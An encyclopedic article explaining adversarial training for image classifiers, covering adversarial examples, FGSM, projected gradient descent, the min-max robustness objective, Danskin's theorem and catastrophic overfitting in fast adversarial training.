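# Adversarial Training: Its Min-Max Objective, Its Limits Against Unseen Attacks, and Its Use in Generative Models and Unlearning

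## Adversarial examples and the first attempts to train on them

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to withstand inputs deliberately altered to make the models fail. Ordinary training fits a model to a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training adds a simulated attacker, which searches at each step for a small change to the current examples that makes the model do badly. The training procedure then adjusts the model to do well on the changed examples. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to language models and image generators. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient against altered inputs. The taxonomy also notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires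 more computation during training. The term is sometimes also used for the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a different method in which one network produces fake data and a second tries to tell it from real data.

### Classifiers and their two gradients

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set. Its input is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 1, giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and horse, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every label.

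The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the network's weights θ, the image x and its label y. Its gradient with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against this gradient while the images stay fixed. The gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the same rate for each pixel value. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels along ∇ₓL to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

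### How large a change, and who makes it

An attacker with no limits could replace the cat with a truck, so the problem needs a measure of how much an image has changed. For example, an attacker might change a three-pixel grey image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The perturbation δ is the difference, (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.07.

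A limit ε on one of these norms fixes the perturbation set, meaning all the changes the attacker may make. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 lets the attacker shift all three pixels by 0.04 at once, while an ℓ1 limit of 0.04 allows a shift of that size in only one pixel. All three norms are crude measures of whether two images look the same to a person. For example, sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large δ that nobody would notice.

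The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on unaltered test images (clean accuracy) to 0% on the same images under attack within that limit (robust accuracy).

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds of black-box attack. In the first, the attacker queries the model many times and uses changes in its scores or labels to infer how to perturb the input. Recent techniques typically need fewer than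 1,000 queries. In the second, called a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, creates an adversarial example against it, and submits that example to the target. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it serves as a worst-case test. It also suits adversarial training, because whoever trains the model has the weights.

### The discovery in deep networks

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to construct them. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked the deep networks that then performed best at image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial example" in their paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

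Given a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, in ℓ2 norm, that made the network output l while keeping x + r a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS, and searched over the weight c for a solution that produced the wrong label. The attack worked on every image they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two brightness levels.

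Fragility to noise alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, because the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51% of digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes with about one sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

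More surprisingly, adversarial examples carry over between networks. The group split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks separately on each. Examples made for one network with minimal perturbations gave a 26.2% error rate on a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on a network trained on the other half, where random noise of about the same size gave 2.4%. When the group enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size stayed below 3%. An attacker without access to the target network can evidently compensate by making a somewhat larger change.

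Szegedy and colleagues also ran the first adversarial training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data of a small MNIST network. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. They measured it on ordinary test images, so it is evidence that the network generalised better but doesn't show whether it resisted attacks better. The L-BFGS search was too slow to repeat inside a large training run.

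### Near-linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such tiny changes work because adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a much simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions.

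A linear model scores an image by w·x, the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel value the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m and there are n pixel values, the score moves by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.04 and weights of size 0.1, the score moves by 0.012 for the three-pixel image and about 12.3 for a CIFAR-10 image, although each pixel value moves by the same amount in both. The difference arises because a CIFAR-10 image has thousands of pixel values, and the attacker can choose the direction of each tiny change so that their effects add up. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the CIFAR-10 score by only about 0.2.

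Deep networks are non-linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the image and applied the same recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the loss, backpropagates it to the pixels, keeps only the signs of the gradient, and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. If the gradient for the three-pixel image were (2.0, −0.3, 0.01) and ε were 0.04, the result would be (0.54, 0.16, 0.84). The third pixel moves as far as the first despite its tiny gradient, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. The attack requires only one gradient computation.

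With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, FGSM made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network (a network of piecewise-linear units) err on 89.4% of examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits without difficulty after a change this large.

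The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters most, adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space, and two networks with similar weights will share many of them. A simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network on 84.6% of the images that both misclassified.

The linear explanation has not held up so well as a complete account of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of input space, so if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They do not, and the path between them is more non-linear than a path in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks which recompute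 the gradient after every small step beat FGSM, which would be odd if the gradient hardly changed between steps. FGSM can still be useful because the signs of the gradient only have to point roughly the right way, which is a much weaker condition than true linearity.

There is still no agreed replacement. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary in about 20 at most. If almost all of image space lies near images the network classifies as cats, then every dog image does too. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets of such images, though this is a correlation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes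 adversarial examples to the way networks pack more features into each layer than the layer has dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker can change one by slightly changing many others. In toy models, more packing made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the packing. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure of packing. Adversarial training requires an attack, but not an explanation of why the attack works.

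### Training on FGSM examples

A one-step attack is cheap enough to run at every update of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of two losses:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Both halves use the same correct label y, and the attacker makes new examples against the current weights each time, so the network cannot rely on resisting only examples made against its earlier weights.

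For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the worst-case perturbation has an exact formula, and the adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant offset. The attack reduces the classification margin, y(w·x + b), by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, but its effect becomes negligible once the model classifies an example by a wide enough margin, while weight decay keeps penalizing the weights. Adversarial training of a maxout network with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 weight penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5%.

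On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the maxout network's ordinary test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it. More importantly, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did misclassify an example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

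To check whether any perturbed training data would have this effect, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on data with random noise of the same maximum size. The noise made practically no difference, and error on FGSM examples stayed at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so a network can handle it perfectly without learning anything about the attack.

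"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested perturbing hidden layers and, unlike the 2013 paper, found that perturbing the input was usually better. In networks whose hidden values had no upper bound, training simply made those values very large, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

The 17.9% error rate was measured only against FGSM, not against stronger attacks. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* that the model remained vulnerable to attacks that take several steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used such an attack during training, and their version of adversarial training became standard.

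### Terms for language models and image generators

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A hidden activation is a number that one layer inside a neural network passes to the next. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed hidden activations in 2013. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of new data. A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, guided at each step by an embedding of the description. Embeddings and hidden activations vary continuously, as pixels do, so an attacker can follow a gradient through them in small steps. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change the word "cat"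 by a small amount such as 0.04.

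## The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues picked an attack, FGSM, and trained on the images it produced. Mądry and colleagues started from the other end. They first wrote down the property that a robust network should have, and then looked for an attack and a training procedure that could achieve it. The property is a low loss on the worst image within the attacker's reach, so the weights should solve

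min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the network's loss on the image after the attacker has added δ, and S is the perturbation set. The maximum over δ, called the inner maximisation, is the attacker's half of the problem, which is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the distribution D. D is unknown, so in practice the average is taken over the training set. The minimum over θ, called the outer minimisation, is the defender's half.

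The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of their online tutorial, Mądry and Kolter point out that this ordering assumes a white-box attacker, who tailors the attack to the finished weights. The attacker can also choose a different δ for each image.

Preparing for the worst case is a much older idea. In papers from 1939 and 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each decision rule by its expected loss in the worst possible state of the world, and choosing the rule with the smallest such loss. Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, uses the same idea to plan with uncertain numbers. An engineer who knows a load only to within 10% designs for the heaviest load in that range. Huang et al. and Shaham et al. had already written min-max versions of adversarial training in 2015,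 but they approximated the attacker with a single step. Mądry et al. added evidence, mostly experimental, that a stronger attack solves the inner problem well enough to be useful in deep networks.

A cross-entropy below ln 2, about 0.693, means that the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability. If the largest loss over S is below this threshold for some image, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify that image, even if it comes from an attack not yet invented. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S. The perturbations in S must also leave the correct label unchanged. An attacker who can shift every pixel value by half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can reliably label the result.

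### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant offset gives the three-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a score of w·x = 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The image has label y = +1, so the positive score is correct, with a margin of 1.2. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−margin)), or about 0.26.

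The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the attacker only needs to minimize the margin. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives the worst-case loss in this way for any of the usual norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.3, the best perturbation is δ = (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which moves every pixel value by the full 0.3 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The image becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), and its score is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15.

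This matches the earlier formula for the worst-case margin, w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Here ‖w‖₁ = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the margin is 1.2 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0.15.

| ℓ∞ limit ε | Worst-case margin | Worst-case logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.80 |

At ε = 0.3, the classifier narrowly withstands every allowed attack on this image. At ε = 0.4, an attack can succeed, and the threshold is 1.2/3.5, or about 0.34. The result also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.3, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which leaves a margin of 0.51.

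The defender updates the weights using the attacked image. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is about −0.46 × (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 gives w = (2.14, −0.77, 0.55). The worst-case margin at ε = 0.3 rises from 0.15 to 0.31, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.62 to 0.55. An ordinary training step on the unaltered image, at the same learning rate, would raise the worst-case margin only to 0.22. Most of the difference comes from the second weight. The second pixel is 0.5 in the attacked image instead of 0.2, so the update shrinks the weight's magnitude much more, which reduces how far the attacker can lower the margin by changing that pixel.

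### Projected gradient descent

No such formula exists for a deep network, because the gradient with respect to the pixels changes as the image changes. FGSM computes the gradient once and ignores this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point in the perturbation set around the original. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips any pixel value that has moved by more than ε back to exactly ε from where it started. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already used repeated FGSM steps in 2016.

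On the linear example, suppose PGD starts at the random perturbation (0.12, −0.15, 0.05), with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Each step lowers the first and third values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The fourth step would take the third value to −0.35, so the projection sets it to −0.3. After five steps, all three values have reached their limits, and δ is the exact solution (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3). The gradient's signs never change here because the classifier is linear. PGD improves on FGSM in deep networks, where the signs change between steps.

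One step of adversarial training with PGD then works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, draw a random starting perturbation δ from S.
3. Repeat k times, with the weights fixed: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ, add α times its sign to δ, and clip δ back into S. Also clip x + δ so that it remains a valid image.
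4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final x + δ, average it over the batch, and move the weights a small step against it.

Mądry and colleagues used k = 7 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports measurements showing that training with seven steps takes roughly seven times as long as ordinary training.

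Without the random start in step 2, a network can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training images and steep right beside them. The random start also makes repeated restarts within one training step unnecessary, since each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up. The weight update uses only attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked and unaltered images equally. Mądry and Kolter note that practitioners often include some unaltered images, which tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

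### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Step 4 treats δ as fixed, although the attacker chose it in response to the current weights, and the best δ changes when the weights do. The gradient of the worst-case loss would therefore seem to need an extra term for the attacker's response.

A 1960s theorem by John Danskin shows when the extra term vanishes. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ in S, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

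∇_θ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* held fixed on the right-hand side. The intuition is that a small change in the weights moves the best δ only slightly, and near a maximum a slight move in δ makes almost no difference to the loss. The linear example confirms this. Differentiating log(1 + exp(0.3‖w‖₁ − w·x)) directly gives −0.46 × (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), the same gradient as before.

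Deep networks do not meet all of these conditions. Many of their units have kinks, which are points where the gradient is undefined. The ReLU, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks hardly matter, because they take up no volume and training will practically never land exactly on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD stops at a local maximum instead of finding the exact one. Every small move from there lowers the loss, but a distant perturbation may produce a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues reply that one can apply the theorem to a smaller set around the perturbation that PGD found, within which it is the true maximum. The update then lowers the worst-case loss within that set, which is progress against a real adversarial example but gives no assurance about the rest of S.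 Mądry and Kolter report, as a rule of thumb from practice, that the theorem seems closer to holding when the attack solves the inner problem better.

When several perturbations tie for the maximum loss, the theorem gives a separate rate of change for each direction in which the weights could move. Mądry and colleagues drew the corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this corollary wrong in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

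The university lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) gives a counterexample. Let the loss be wδ, with a single weight w and δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and if the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1. A step against the gradient makes w negative, so |w| increases. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference works for smooth functions, but |w| rises in both directions from zero.

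At w = 0, |w| is already at its minimum, so no step could lower it. With two weights, the update can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose the loss is θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with δ again between −1 and 1, so that the worst case is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ = (1, 0), the worst-case loss is 1, and every δ gives this loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (0.9, −0.2). This lowers the loss at δ = 1 to 0.5 but raises it at δ = −1 to 1.3. Lowering θ₁ by 0.1 and leaving θ₂ at 0 would have reduced the worst-case loss to 0.9.

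The remedy is to use the tied perturbations together. When the loss is convex in the weights, as it is here, the valid gradients of the worst-case loss are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem in this form. Averaging (1, 2) and (1, −2) gives (1, 0), and a step against this gradient lowers only θ₁. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the same principle. It computes many strong perturbations per image and looks for a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside each layer. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot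 explain this. Cevher concludes that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

Even when the attacker's maximum is computed exactly, the outer problem can be harder than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied linear logistic regression under an ℓ∞ limit, on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the worst allowed changes. They proved that, for any constant learning rate, the direction of the weights converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. But the remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which falls only from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion.

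The loss behaves less well than the direction. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step, even with a large learning rate. For the adversarial version, Feng and Paudice constructed datasets on which the loss increases infinitely often. They also showed that for any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above its minimum for that many steps, by at least an amount that depends only on ε. The loss still approaches its minimum on any single dataset, so the second result concerns worst-case training time.

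### Many maxima of similar height

PGD finds only local maxima of the loss, so its usefulness depends on how far these fall below the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

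For each image and network, the 100,000 final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. The adversarially trained networks had much lower losses than the ordinary ones. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

The runs found different perturbations. These maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and pairs of them were nearly at right angles. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so no single FGSM step could have found them.

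Mądry and colleagues compare this to a familiar belief about ordinary training, that a network's loss has many local minima in its weights, most of them about equally good. If the same holds for the attacker, it doesn't much matter which maximum PGD finds. But the result also means that distant perturbations often nearly tie, which can cause the same problem as an exact tie. In the two-weight example, a small step could still raise the worst-case loss if the loss at δ = −1 started slightly below the loss at δ = 1. Fresh random starts may help by exposing the network to different maxima during training, though this is a guess.

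### Network capacity and accuracy

The network must also be able to learn to resist the attacks found during training. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed images around each point. A simple boundary that separates the points themselves, which is enough for an ordinary classifier, may cut through these boxes. A robust boundary can therefore need to be much more complicated, which requires a larger network.

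On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. Even small networks classified digits well after ordinary training, but the smallest ones gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. The worst-case training loss fell steadily as the networks grew.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide. After PGD training, the wider network scored 87.3% on clean images, against 79.4% for the narrower one, but its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was only slightly higher, at 45.8% against 43.7%. The training method affected robust accuracy far more than width did. With ordinary training, the wide network scored 95.2% on clean images but 3.5% under the same attack, and with FGSM training it scored 0% under attack.

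The main results for the larger PGD-trained networks were as follows:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the number of steps used in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

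More steps and restarts kept lowering accuracy on MNIST, but only by a few points in total. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". On both datasets, examples transferred from a copy of the network lowered accuracy less than attacks on the network itself.

MNIST was an unusually favourable case. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer just compared each pixel with a threshold. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, a threshold removes most small changes without losing the digit. Photographs are full of intermediate shades, so thresholding would discard much of the picture. Even on MNIST, thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When the group built these features into a network by hand and trained it normally,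 PGD fooled it on every test image.

The networks did as well or better at values of ε below the training limit, but on MNIST their accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed that limit of 0.3.

### From PGD to all first-order attacks

These accuracies lack the guarantee that an exact solution of the inner problem would give, because PGD finds a perturbation in S with a high loss but not necessarily the highest. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the procedure as an approximation to the worst-case objective.

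Mądry and Kolter describe two ways to get a real guarantee. Exact search is far too slow to run inside a training loop. Convex relaxation replaces the network with a simpler outer approximation and computes an upper bound on the loss. Training on that bound can produce provable robustness, but in their account, training on PGD examples gives better clean accuracy and robust accuracy against the best attacks available.

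Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, which aims to stop attackers with limited computing power rather than all conceivable attackers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

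The 100,000 restarts are weaker evidence for the conjecture than they may seem. The runs started from different points but all used the same rule for taking steps, so any weakness in that rule would affect every run. The white-box attacks in the paper's accuracy tests were also all FGSM or PGD, some with a different loss.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) changed PGD's stepping rule. Their attack, Auto-PGD, begins with very large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. It also adds momentum, so each step partly continues the one before. They tested it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, using 1,000 images for each. Ordinary PGD, even with momentum and 1,000 steps, levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD for every fixed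 step size they tried. Auto-PGD also uses only gradients, so PGD is not the strongest first-order attack.

However, the conjecture is about *significantly* better maxima, and the difference was modest on average. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the function that the attack maximises made more difference. Auto-PGD reduced the average to 48.53% when it used a loss based on differences between label scores instead of cross-entropy.

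The choice of loss matters because the perturbation that raises cross-entropy most doesn't always cause an error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) base their argument on this mismatch in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, and Cevher illustrates it with a picture of a dog and four possible labels. With one perturbation, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51. With another, it gives "dog" 0.26 and the other three labels 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the second perturbation, even though the network still answers correctly. A high worst-case loss therefore doesn't show that an error exists, although a low one still rules out errors.

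The proposed fix gives the attacker and defender different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises that label's score relative to the correct label's, then keeps the most successful perturbation. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 comparison, which used ten attack steps for each method, the best network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 44.32% under Auto-PGD, compared with 44.36% for ordinary PGD training. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 44.12% with the new method and 42.62% with PGD training.

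## How training fails when the simulated attack is weak

A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to handle them without becoming robust to PGD. This happened to the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

One way training can fail when the simulated attack is weak is label leaking, a term Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in 2016. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of signs it adds to an image depends on that label. Because the attack always computes this pattern in the same simple way, the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. It may then classify attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones.

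One large step can also miss a peak in the loss. Suppose that along the direction FGSM takes, the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 2.1 halfway to the limit and 0.1 at the limit. FGSM steps directly to the limit, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the midpoint, where that probability is only 0.12. Training on FGSM examples never penalises the high loss at the midpoint.

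At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) evaluates FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks described below. Robust accuracy was 61.58% at ε = 4/255 but 0.00% at 8/255, where clean accuracy was still 84.89%.

### Free and fast adversarial training

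Researchers kept returning to one-step attacks because PGD training is slow. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which gets the pixel gradient and the weight gradient from a single backward pass. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes the procedure, in which the network trains on the same batch of images m times in a row, typically eight. Each time, the method moves the perturbation by a full FGSM step, clips it to the limit, and updates the weights. The next batch starts from the last batch's perturbation. Dividing the number of passes over the dataset by m keeps the total computation near that of ordinary training.

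Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a non-zero perturbation. To test this, they changed only FGSM's starting point. Their "fast" adversarial training draws δ at random from the perturbation set, takes one FGSM step of size α, and clips the result. It needs two backward passes per update, one for the pixels and one for the weights.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training with perturbations that started at zero gave 0.00% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Starting from a random perturbation raised accuracy to 44.01%, and also using a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, about 4.6 points higher than the best of these FGSM results.

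The one-step attack accounts for only a small part of the time saved. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, the original PGD training run took about 83 hours. Using a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and half-precision arithmetic cut the time seven-step PGD training needed to reach 45% robust accuracy to 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with the one-step attack reduced it to 6.3 minutes. Free training took 17.4 minutes with the same improvements.

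To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and verified them with an exact search at ε = 0.1. They proved that 96.8% of test images were safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Goodwin and colleagues extended the method to the ℓ2 norm, where it was about three times as fast as seven-step PGD training. Their one-step networks did better against small perturbations but worse against large ones.

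### Catastrophic overfitting

The random start stopped working when Wong and colleagues lengthened the step to 16/255, and robust accuracy went back to 0.00%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness suddenly loses all of it against PGD, even on the training images, but still resists FGSM.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse in a network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The one-step attack had been adequate until a change in the network made it useless. Before the collapse, the average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% above the loss that FGSM found.

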